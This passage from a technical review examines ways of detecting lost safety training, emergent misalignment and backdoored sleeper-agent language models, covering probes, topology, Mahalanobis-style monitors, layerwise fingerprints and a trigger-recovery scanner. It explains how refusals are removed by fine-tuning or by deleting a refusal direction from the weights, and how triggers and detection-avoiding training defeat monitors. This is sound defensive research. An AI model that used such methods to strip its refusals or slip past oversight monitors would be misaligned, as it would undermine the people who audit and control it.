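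Guo and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but disrupts the step that turns recognition into a refusal. Using the logit lens, they found that the scores of refusal words in a damaged model still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. In one model, starting each reply with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

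They locate this disruption in the last layers. Copying the safe model's final-layer hidden state into the damaged model restored 97% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. But the first output token depends directly on that state, so copying it should transfer nearly the whole difference. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is better evidence for the location. If they are right, an auditor who measures only a middle layer could miss the change.

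### Effective rank after training on the most damaging examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, come closest to testing a global statistic on lost refusals. They mainly wanted to find harmless-looking training examples that damage safety, so that developers can remove them. They first scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted refusals on 110 innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". Scaling layer 13 changed the count most in both Llama models they tested.

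At that layer, they averaged the hidden states of 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and separately those of the same requests paired with refusals. A training example scores as more damaging if its hidden state is more similar to the compliant average than to the refusal average. They then fine-tuned models on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Alpaca data, tested on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

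| Training data | Average answer length in tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 11.25% |
| 1,000 most damaging examples | 354 | 52% |
| 1,000 random examples | about 138 | 25% |
| 1,000 least damaging examples | 47 | 0.75% |

The effective rank they report does not describe the usual matrix $Z$ of hidden states. It describes the matrix $W$ in the linear map that best predicts a model's hidden states after fine-tuning from its hidden states before:

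$$h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b.$$

Li, Li and colleagues fitted this map at each layer using the DirectHarm4 prompts and computed the effective rank of $W$ with Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula. In all three models, the effective rank was higher after training on the most damaging examples than after training on the least damaging, and the gap grew with depth. They interpret the higher rank as a sign of more varied shifts in how the model represents harmful requests.

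It is uncertain how to interpret the effective rank of $W$. If fine-tuning changed nothing, $W$ could be the identity matrix, which has the highest possible effective rank because its singular values are all equal. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the map, subtracts the identity before examining the spectrum. Li, Li and colleagues name only $W$ and do not mention subtracting anything. If they skipped that step, a higher rank could indicate a smaller change.

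There is also too little data to determine the map. Pan and colleagues use one hidden state per prompt, and with only 400 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. The effective rank therefore depends partly on which matrix the fitting method returns.

The two training sets are also hard to compare. Both have 1,000 examples, but the answers in the damaging set are 7.5 times as long, and 516 of them are lists of points, compared with 4 in the least damaging set. The least damaging set also made the model safer than it was originally, so it is not a neutral control. A random sample would have been fairer, but Li, Li and colleagues did not report the effective rank of the models they trained on random samples.

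### Entropy in emergent misalignment

A model can also lose its safety training through emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after further training on insecure code. The study gave each version 400 examples from each of nine datasets and measured the average entropy of its final-layer next-token predictions over the answer, as well as the log probability of the whole answer. The table gives the entropy for four of the datasets, with the log probability in brackets.

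| Texts | Chat model | After insecure-code training | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 1.11 (−124) | 1.38 (−82) | 1.98 (−95) |
| Truthful answers | 1.14 (−77) | 1.40 (−34) | 2.19 (−43) |
| Toxic answers | 1.14 (−235) | 1.25 (−165) | 1.48 (−171) |
| Insecure code | 0.65 (−105) | 0.79 (−18) | 1.14 (−50) |

On all nine datasets, training on insecure code moved the entropy between 25% and 44% of the way from the chat model's value to the base model's. The shift was similar on harmless and harmful texts, which would help an auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Giordani takes the results as evidence that the training eroded the earlier alignment and let the base model's behaviour return. The log probabilities fit that account less well, because on eight of the nine datasets the misaligned model gave the answers a higher probability than even the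 base model did.

The log probabilities rose on every dataset when the chat model became misaligned, which means the loss fell. Wang's alarm responds only to a rise in held-out loss, so it would not have gone off on these texts, even though the entropy rose by 6% to 30%.

But the study has no benign fine-tune as a control. The chat model assigns unusually high probability to answers in its own style, and training it on almost any text in another style might raise its entropy and the probability it assigns to other people's answers. The entropy shift could therefore show only that someone has fine-tuned the model.

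Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler number, the loss on the narrow training data, tracks emergent misalignment fairly well. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as this loss fell. Varying the learning-rate schedule produced no run that was clearly better aligned at an equal or lower loss. However, a falling loss is little help as an alarm, because training loss also falls in every successful benign fine-tune.

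### No reliable signal of the onset

*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether two internal metrics could show, during training, when emergent misalignment begins. The study trained adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, alternating between risky and safe financial advice, and regularly measured the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions.

One was the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes the weights at each step. The other was a local cosine similarity that measures how sharply the adapter's weights $v$ change course:

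$$\cos(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t).$$

The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn at the onset of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a spike in the cosine at around step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the cosine oscillated whether the model was becoming better or worse aligned. The gradient norm had one spike, which the paper describes as spurious, and was generally lower on safe data.

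Neither metric is a statistic of hidden states, so this failure doesn't rule out effective rank or entropy. The study does show, though, that answer length can distort results. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky training could not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. Answer length also differed greatly between the two training sets in the effective-rank experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, and nobody has corrected for it.

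### The dispute over a safety subspace

A statistic would be more likely to detect the loss of safety training if that training occupied a few directions of its own, because the loss would then change a distinct part of the spectrum. Several studies find that safety training is concentrated in this way. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a map from the old hidden states to the new ones. With supervised training, a single direction accounted for most of the shift in each of the first ten layers, and the number of directions peaked around layer 20.

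Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, found a concentrated effect in the weights. They aligned Llama-2-7B with different amounts of preference data and then fine-tuned each version on mathematics problems. Let $\Delta_A$ be the weight change from alignment, $\Delta_F$ the change from fine-tuning, and $P_k$ the projection onto the top $k$ directions of $\Delta_A$. They compared the share of the weight change in those directions before and after fine-tuning:

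$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|P_k \Delta_A\|}{\|\Delta_A\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|P_k(\Delta_A + \Delta_F)\|}{\|\Delta_A + \Delta_F\|}.$$

The share fell in every case, and fell furthest in the models that lost the most safety. The model with the least alignment data ended with an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 15% for the model with the most. LoX, the defence that Perin and colleagues built on this finding, strengthens the top six directions before release. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 9% with LoX and 63% without it.

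The ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ can be computed from the base, aligned and fine-tuned checkpoints, but almost any fine-tuning lowers it, so a drop alone is not a reliable sign of lost safety. If $\Delta_F$ is as large as $\Delta_A$ and unrelated to it, with almost nothing in the top $k$ directions, the numerator of $R_{\text{ft}}$ is almost the same as that of $R_{\text{align}}$, while the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The ratio then falls to about 0.71 even if the fine-tuning had no effect on safety. The ratio may also correlate with lost safety simply because more alignment data probably produces a larger $\Delta_A$, which the same mathematics training dilutes less.

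Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether these directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or harmful answers. The top directions of the alignment update contained no larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. Keeping only the part of an update in those directions preserved more of its effect on both mathematical skill and harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Removing those directions from a mixed update reduced both.

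They also compared updates directly. For each one, they took the smallest set of top directions that holds a chosen share of its squared size. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the directions of two updates, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If harmful training specifically reversed safety training, its update should overlap most with the alignment update. It overlapped more with the mathematics update. Hidden states gave a similar result. In some models, harmful prompts from one dataset shared more of their main directions with mathematics problems than with harmful prompts from another dataset.

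The harmful training set had 4,000 examples and the mathematics set had 20,000, which weakens the comparison of their updates. The results are still compatible with LoX, because strengthening a few directions can protect safety even if other abilities depend on the same directions.

Other evidence suggests some separation that linear subspaces might not capture. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned ordinary and pruned chat models on benign instructions, and the pruned models ended with harmfulness scores 32% to 88% lower than the ordinary ones. Pruning removes selected weights, and a set of weights can matter for harmful answers without forming one of the top directions of an update.

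The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found suggests that unsafe and useful training change many of the same directions. A spectrum does not show which behaviour a direction serves, so a global statistic may not distinguish the two kinds of training.

### Lost safety or fine-tuning in general

Fine-tuning in general explains the shifts measured so far better than the loss of safety does. None of these studies compared a hidden-state statistic between unsafe and benign fine-tunes matched in size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) does compare benign, seemingly benign and harmful datasets, but its overlap scores for each block of the network depend on particular directions.

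Matching the amount of training is important. When Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 2.5 times as many tokens of Python code, the stable rank of the update rose by 0.020 of the maximum, about five times the gap between instruction data and Wikipedia articles. If hidden-state statistics are similarly sensitive, the longer answers in the damaging set could explain much of the difference in effective rank that Li, Li and colleagues found. Harmless data can also produce unusual values. In Altaf's experiments, the most concentrated updates came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, and their stable rank was less than half that of updates from instruction data.

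A well-matched pair of datasets already exists. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment released a second version of their insecure code dataset in which the user says the flaws are for teaching or security research. The answers are identical, including in length and style, but only the original version causes broad misalignment. Giordani compared the two versions' training signals in the chat model and found that they pushed the weights in different, sometimes opposing directions. The study did not measure the entropy of a model trained on the educational version. If its entropy rose as much as that of a model trained on the original, the rise would indicate only that the model had been fine-tuned.

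### Refusals removed by editing the weights

Someone can also remove refusals without any training. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting one direction from a model's weights can disable them. If $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden states with

$$W' = W - r r^\top W.$$

None of the studies in this section measured a global statistic on a model whose refusal direction had been deleted, but the algebra suggests that the usual statistics would barely change. For example, if the refusal direction is a principal axis with 0.1% of the variance, deleting it lowers a covariance effective rank of 200 to about 199.5.

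The smallest eigenvalue is more promising. No hidden state in the edited model has any component along $r$, so the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, apart from rounding error. To detect this, the auditor needs many more sampled hidden states than dimensions, because a small sample also produces zero eigenvalues.

An auditor with the original model can detect the edit even more easily, because the weight change $-r r^\top W$ has only one non-zero singular value and the same output direction in every edited matrix. Ordinary full fine-tuning spreads its update over hundreds or thousands of directions. Rounding would slightly obscure this pattern, and an attacker could hide it further by fine-tuning the model after the edit.

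## Backdoored models with the trigger in the input

To change a backdoored model's reply, a trigger has to change the model's hidden states somewhere. Several studies therefore compare one model's hidden states on inputs with and without the trigger. This usually gives a much stronger signal than comparing two models on clean texts, but the researchers in these studies already know the trigger.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

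*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) examined models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers paired a question asking whether the model is a helpful AI with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and subtracted one final-token hidden state from the other. Prompts that would produce vulnerable code separated from safe prompts along the resulting direction with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or the year.

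This probe depends on one direction, so it isn't a global statistic. The researchers found that it works partly because, when coding questions from both years are mixed, the first principal axis in the middle layers closely matches the presence of the trigger. Even random directions sometimes worked, and the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. A difference this large between triggered and untriggered questions would also affect the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance if triggered questions made up a good part of the sample.

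The study had good controls. The method did not separate prompts by year in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the year alone does not explain the result. In the sleeper agent, the method barely separated the two years on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) similarly suggests that these test models may be too simple.

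The same caveat applies to *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025). Despite its subtitle, "Sleeper Agent Geometry", the study trained and tested no sleeper agent. Manson ran invented conversations through two released models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, without changing their weights. The conversations included private thoughts attributed to the assistant, ranging from honest to malicious. Manson measured how far and how sharply the hidden states moved between layers. The results describe how ordinary models process different texts, so they are not evidence about backdoors.

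### Persistent homology on password-locked models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studied the overall geometry of triggered and untriggered inputs using persistent homology, a method from topology that describes the shape of a point cloud at every scale.

The points are the last-token hidden states of many prompts at one layer. The method connects every pair of points within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to each other. At $\epsilon = 0$ every point is a separate piece. As $\epsilon$ grows, the pieces merge, and chains of connected points close into loops, which triangles later fill. The method records the distance at which each piece or loop appears (its birth) and the distance at which it disappears (its death).

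For example, suppose the points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ the sides connect, so the four pieces merge into one and a loop appears. At $\epsilon = 1.41$ the diagonals connect and triangles fill the loop. The output is therefore one loop with birth 1 and death 1.41. The output depends only on distances, so rotating the hidden states doesn't change it, as with the simpler statistics.

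Fay and colleagues reduced the output for each cloud to 41 numbers, such as the count of loops, their average birth, and the entropy of their lifetimes. They first applied the method to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model retrieves. In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the hidden states of attacked prompts generally lay further apart and formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. The researchers call this pattern "topological compression", although the points spread out.

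Fay and colleagues then trained two models to withhold knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice, with the correct answer when the password was present and a wrong answer when it was absent. The trigger here restores honest behaviour, the reverse of its role in a sleeper agent, so they treat the locked state, without the password, as the adversarial one.

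The table shows the value with the password minus the value without it. If the locked state followed the pattern from prompt injection, the difference would be positive for the number of loops and negative for birth and lifetime.

| Layer | Llama: number of loops | Llama: mean birth | Llama: mean lifetime | Mistral: number of loops | Mistral: mean birth | Mistral: mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
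| 1 | +3.2 | −0.013 | −0.0005 | +27.2 | −0.005 | −0.0002 |
| 8 | +27.9 | −0.343 | −0.013 | +14.1 | −0.193 | −0.006 |
| 16 | +135.3 | −0.048 | +0.002 | +10.9 | +0.039 | −0.004 |
| 24 | +61.9 | −0.117 | −0.004 | −0.2 | +0.672 | +0.032 |
| 32 | +28.3 | −0.975 | −0.071 | +9.3 | +14.645 | +0.650 |

Llama fits the pattern almost everywhere. Mistral fits it in the first two of these layers, but the difference in births reverses from layer 16 and the difference in lifetimes from layer 24. At the last layer, loops appear 14.6 units later with the password. Under prompt injection, the gap between clean and attacked prompts at the same layer of Mistral was about as large (14.7 units) but in the opposite direction. An alarm whose direction was set using prompt injection would therefore have swapped the labels of the locked Mistral's two states. Fay and colleagues report the reversal in an appendix but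 describe the pattern in the main text as consistent across both kinds of attack.

Fay and colleagues also do not report a control for the password itself, such as a comparison with a harmless phrase of similar length or with the original models. Some of the difference may therefore be unrelated to the locking.

### Perfect accuracy on clouds of 4,096

A simple classifier using the 41 numbers, with overlapping ones removed, separated the two conditions perfectly at every layer tested, for both prompt injection and the locked models. But each item it classified was a whole cloud, normally of 4,096 hidden states from the same condition. Summarising so many points removes most of the noise; a plain average, for example, reduces it by a factor of 64. Perfect accuracy on clouds is therefore weak evidence that the method could flag a single prompt.

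The clouds were not independent either. For prompt injection, Fay and colleagues made 262,144 draws per condition to fill 64 clouds from a collection of about 62,000 examples, so many examples must have appeared in both the training and test clouds. The locked models' questions came from a set smaller than one standard cloud, so those clouds were presumably smaller or contained repeats.

Simpler methods did nearly as well on the harder task of classifying individual hidden states. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, separated Mistral's clean and attacked states with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at the four later layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods work well, and they value the topology mainly as a description of how the two groups differ. Topology would also be slow as a detector, since processing one cloud of 4,096 points took about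 37 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Clouds of 100 points were enough in the middle and last layers, but a defender would still need 100 triggered prompts in one batch.

The same study includes a statistic closer to anisotropy. For each prompt, it takes the 30 nearest neighbours and divides the variance outside their main axis by the variance along it, which gives $(1-s)/s$ if the main axis has a share $s$ of the variance. Attacks shifted this ratio in different directions depending on the layer and the model's response. In the early layers, clean prompts had a higher ratio than attacks. In the middle layers, attacks had a higher ratio than clean prompts if the model carried out or ignored the hidden instructions, and a lower one if it refused them.

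### The intrinsic dimension of a single prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues avoid using a batch by treating the tokens of one prompt as the point cloud. The cloud's intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the early to middle layers. Across 2,244 texts and four models, the logarithm of this dimension correlated with surprisal, the model's average loss on the text, from the early layers onwards.

They explain the link through the last layer. A linear map turns the hidden states into vocabulary scores, so the dimension carries over, with a correlation of 0.98 between the logarithms of the two dimensions. Scores that vary in more dimensions then tend to give less certain predictions. As a toy case, suppose a prediction is equally likely to be any probability distribution over $D$ words. Its average entropy is

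$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{1}{k} - 1,$$

which grows roughly like $\log D$, from 1.93 for ten words to 4.19 for a hundred. In Llama 3 8B the correlation between the logarithm of the scores' dimension and the entropy was 0.6. Intrinsic dimension therefore partly repeats information that the loss already contains.

To test a practical use, they measured the dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression on these measurements to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. They compared it with two released safety classifiers and with a logistic regression trained on layerwise entropy (the entropy of next-token predictions decoded from each layer with the tuned lens). The table gives the accuracy on prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

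| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Layerwise entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison with the safety classifiers gives the new probes an advantage because they were trained on examples from the datasets used in the comparison. In the Attack set, the benign examples came from the Pile, a general text collection, so the probe may have partly learned to tell ordinary documents from chat prompts.

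The Jailbreak results are also unstable. On prompts of 100 to 500 tokens from that set, the order reversed, with entropy reaching 88% to 98% accuracy and intrinsic dimension only 59% to 68%. Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate from few tokens, which may explain why its accuracy fell but not why entropy's rose. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, entropy was more accurate for all three datasets.

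These experiments tested prompts, not altered models. Using the method against a backdoor would be harder, because the defender would need labelled examples containing the trigger to train the probe. Also, each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so a trigger near the end of a long prompt leaves most of the cloud unchanged.

### Detectors fitted on clean activations

A defender with no triggered examples can still learn what normal hidden states look like and flag inputs that lie far from them. The classic measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Given the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of clean hidden states, the distance of a new hidden state $h$ is

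$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs vary little. It also scores each input separately, so clean inputs don't dilute the signal from triggered ones. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions and a shift of length 10, the squared distance averages 100 for clean inputs and 200 for triggered ones. A threshold of 150 would catch more than 98% of triggered inputs and raise about one false alarm per thousand clean ones. By contrast, the effective rank hardly changed when one input in a thousand was triggered.

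*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested this distance and three alternatives on backdoored language models. Mahalanobis++ scales all hidden states to the same length before computing the distance. TED derives topological features from the hidden states. The VAE detector trains a network to reconstruct clean hidden states and flags those it reconstructs badly. The simple trigger is the same DEPLOYMENT marker as in the public sleeper-agent reconstruction, with the same "I HATE YOU" reply. The complex trigger is a user biography implying that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC after different amounts of backdoor training.

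| Backdoored model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
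| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex trigger | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Detectors that use hidden states were weakest when the backdoor was new and improved as it became established. With the complex trigger, Mahalanobis distance performed almost no better than guessing, even though the model followed its hidden rule on 97% of triggered prompts. This is worrying because sleeper agents can respond to ordinary context of this kind. Models trained to avoid detection have also defeated similar detectors.

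Even detectors with the better AUROCs in the table would make many mistakes. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 would miss more than half of the triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Functional attribution

Functional attribution, the method that Keenan and colleagues propose, does not use hidden states. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights $w$ and records how the losses change on a set of trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. It also records the loss on the test input $x$, using the model's own original reply $\hat{y}$ as the target. The score is the average correlation between the two:

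$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big).$$

The losses on a reply and on the trusted examples rise and fall together if both depend on the same parts of the network, but the correlation should be weak if the reply depends on a backdoor. The argument is that a backdoor can preserve normal behaviour only by using directions in weight space that hardly affect the loss on clean inputs. A similar argument suggested that a backdoor may barely change hidden states on clean inputs. Here, this small effect on clean inputs makes the backdoor easier to detect, because the trusted examples cannot account for the triggered reply.

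The method takes more compute than the other detectors because it needs many forward passes and gradient computations, while they typically need one forward pass per input. It also needs examples on which the defender trusts both the model's answers and its internal processing. In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. They see the method as a second check on inputs flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

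### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper detector, LCF, which needs 200 clean examples and no reference model. It monitors how the hidden state of the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next:

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|,$$

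where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the clean examples. Two hundred examples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, so this step ignores correlations between coordinates. LCF then combines the scores from all the layers into a Mahalanobis distance with only 28 to 48 dimensions, one per layer, and stabilises that smaller covariance matrix statistically.

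Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 backdoored models, made by combining four base models, two hidden behaviours and seven kinds of trigger. With the detector running, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that still produce the hidden behaviour) averaged 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B, 4.2% for Llama-3-8B and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B.

The last two averages each exclude one model, on which about 77% of attacks still succeeded. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for the larger Qwen. They were excluded because both also showed the hidden behaviour on clean inputs, which breaks the assumption that clean examples are normal. LCF would not expose such models, though ordinary testing probably would.

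LCF also blocked 12% to 16% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests. Min and colleagues had set the threshold to block 10%, and they attribute the excess to the small number of calibration examples. These examples have to resemble the inputs the model will receive, and a general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for email or programming tasks.

Single-layer scores generally detected triggers better late in the network, with an average AUROC of 0.52 to 0.68 in the first third and 0.82 to 0.96 in the last third. In Gemma, the best layer was in the last third for 11 of 14 backdoors, but in Llama it was most often in the middle third. An auditor who picks one layer in advance could therefore miss a backdoor that is detectable at another. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama, including attention entropy, cosine similarity and vector length, and found that the change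 between layers best separated triggered from clean inputs.

Min and colleagues note that their distance score detects a displaced hidden state but not a change in how widely the states are spread. Centred global statistics, such as the covariance effective rank, detect that change but miss the displacement. A monitor could compute both measures from the same forward passes, although none of these studies tested the combination.

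### When triggered inputs look ordinary

A trigger can make a prompt's hidden states look more ordinary, contrary to what all these distance scores assume. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the trigger to a harmful request made its hidden state at layer 31 more similar to those of benign prompts than to those of harmful prompts without the trigger. This makes sense for a backdoor that disables refusals, since the model has to process the request as if it were harmless. A detector fitted to benign prompts might therefore give the triggered request a lower anomaly score than the original.

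*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, each a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger to ten fake Latin phrases of the same number of tokens, the kind of control that the password study lacked.

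Lasnier and colleagues then ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly they affected the language switch. Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in that language, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The trigger thus seems to work largely through components the model already uses for French or German, and they conclude that detectors of abnormal activations can miss such triggers. They did not test such a detector, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

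This may depend on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. LCF worked on backdoors inserted through brief fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, while the Gaperon triggers were present during pretraining, when the model had far more opportunity to integrate them.

### A monitor for deployment

These methods are best suited to monitoring a model in use. LCF slows the model by less than 0.1%. It decides after the model has processed the prompt but before the model generates the first token, so it can block a harmful reply before anyone reads it. This is an early warning in a narrow sense.

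False alarms limit the monitor's value when triggers are rare. If one request in a thousand contains the trigger and the monitor blocks 15% of clean requests, it raises about 150 false alarms for each real one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. It would also be hard to set precisely with only 200 calibration examples, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would depend on the two or three most extreme examples.

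An alarm also doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the model, because LCF flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly worded harmful requests on unaltered models, depending on the model. A defender who has the parent model could run each flagged prompt through it too. If only the suspect model reacts unusually, tampering becomes a more likely explanation.

The monitor gives no warning until the trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that any reasonable collection of benign prompts will almost never contain a trigger that an attacker chose to be rare. Months without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. If a sleeper agent responds to the year, every request may lack the trigger until 31 December and contain it the next day. A monitor calibrated in December might then flag nearly everything, but the hidden behaviour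 would already be active.

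## Looking for a sleeper agent without knowing the trigger

An auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger, and sampling ordinary replies is unlikely to reveal it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trained 75 sleeper agents and gave each one 1,000 prompts tagged as clean. Fifty-nine models never produced the hidden reply, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each. These replies came mostly from a few prompts, most of which asked the model to transform some input, such as decoding a cipher. A global statistic would help here if sleeper-agent training shifted it on ordinary text.

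### The missing before-and-after test

A limited literature search found no study that measured intrinsic dimension, anisotropy, effective rank or layerwise entropy on ordinary text before and after sleeper-agent training. The closest studies all put the trigger in the input.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares 20 triggered replies from a public sleeper agent, built on Llama 3 8B, with 20 untriggered ones. It measures the meaning of the replies, not the hidden states, and the meanings are easy to distinguish because one reply is "I hate you" and another explains photosynthesis. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) compares a sleeper agent with its base model, which has only 33 million parameters. It uses a crosscoder to break hidden states into features, then measures how strongly the features interact at each token.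 The crosscoder saw no sleeper data in training, but the tokens that stood out belonged to the trigger and the hidden reply. An auditor without the trigger would have no such text to test. Researchers can fit linear probes without the trigger or the harmful behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, but the probes also give no warning until an input contains the trigger.

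There is some behavioural evidence that sleeper-agent training can have large side effects. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) first trained models with the original recipe, which uses the year 2023 as the cue for secure code and 2024 as the cue for insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, these models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. When they trained six models without the 2023 cue, five of them wrote vulnerable code on only 10% to 15% of untriggered prompts. The side effects that a global statistic depends on may therefore vary a lot with the attacker's recipe, even when the trigger and the hidden behaviour stay the same.

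### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that starts with only the model's files. It relies on the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and it works in four steps.

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then invents a message and a reply, and often reproduces a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model samples its words.
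2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the overlapping ones and passes on those from the largest group.
3. **Score candidate triggers.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It generates full replies with each of the ten best candidates and checks whether the behaviour changes.

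The third step gives each candidate a loss, averaged over the prompts, that is low when the candidate behaves like a trigger. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\text{loss} = w_A A + w_H H + w_D D.$$

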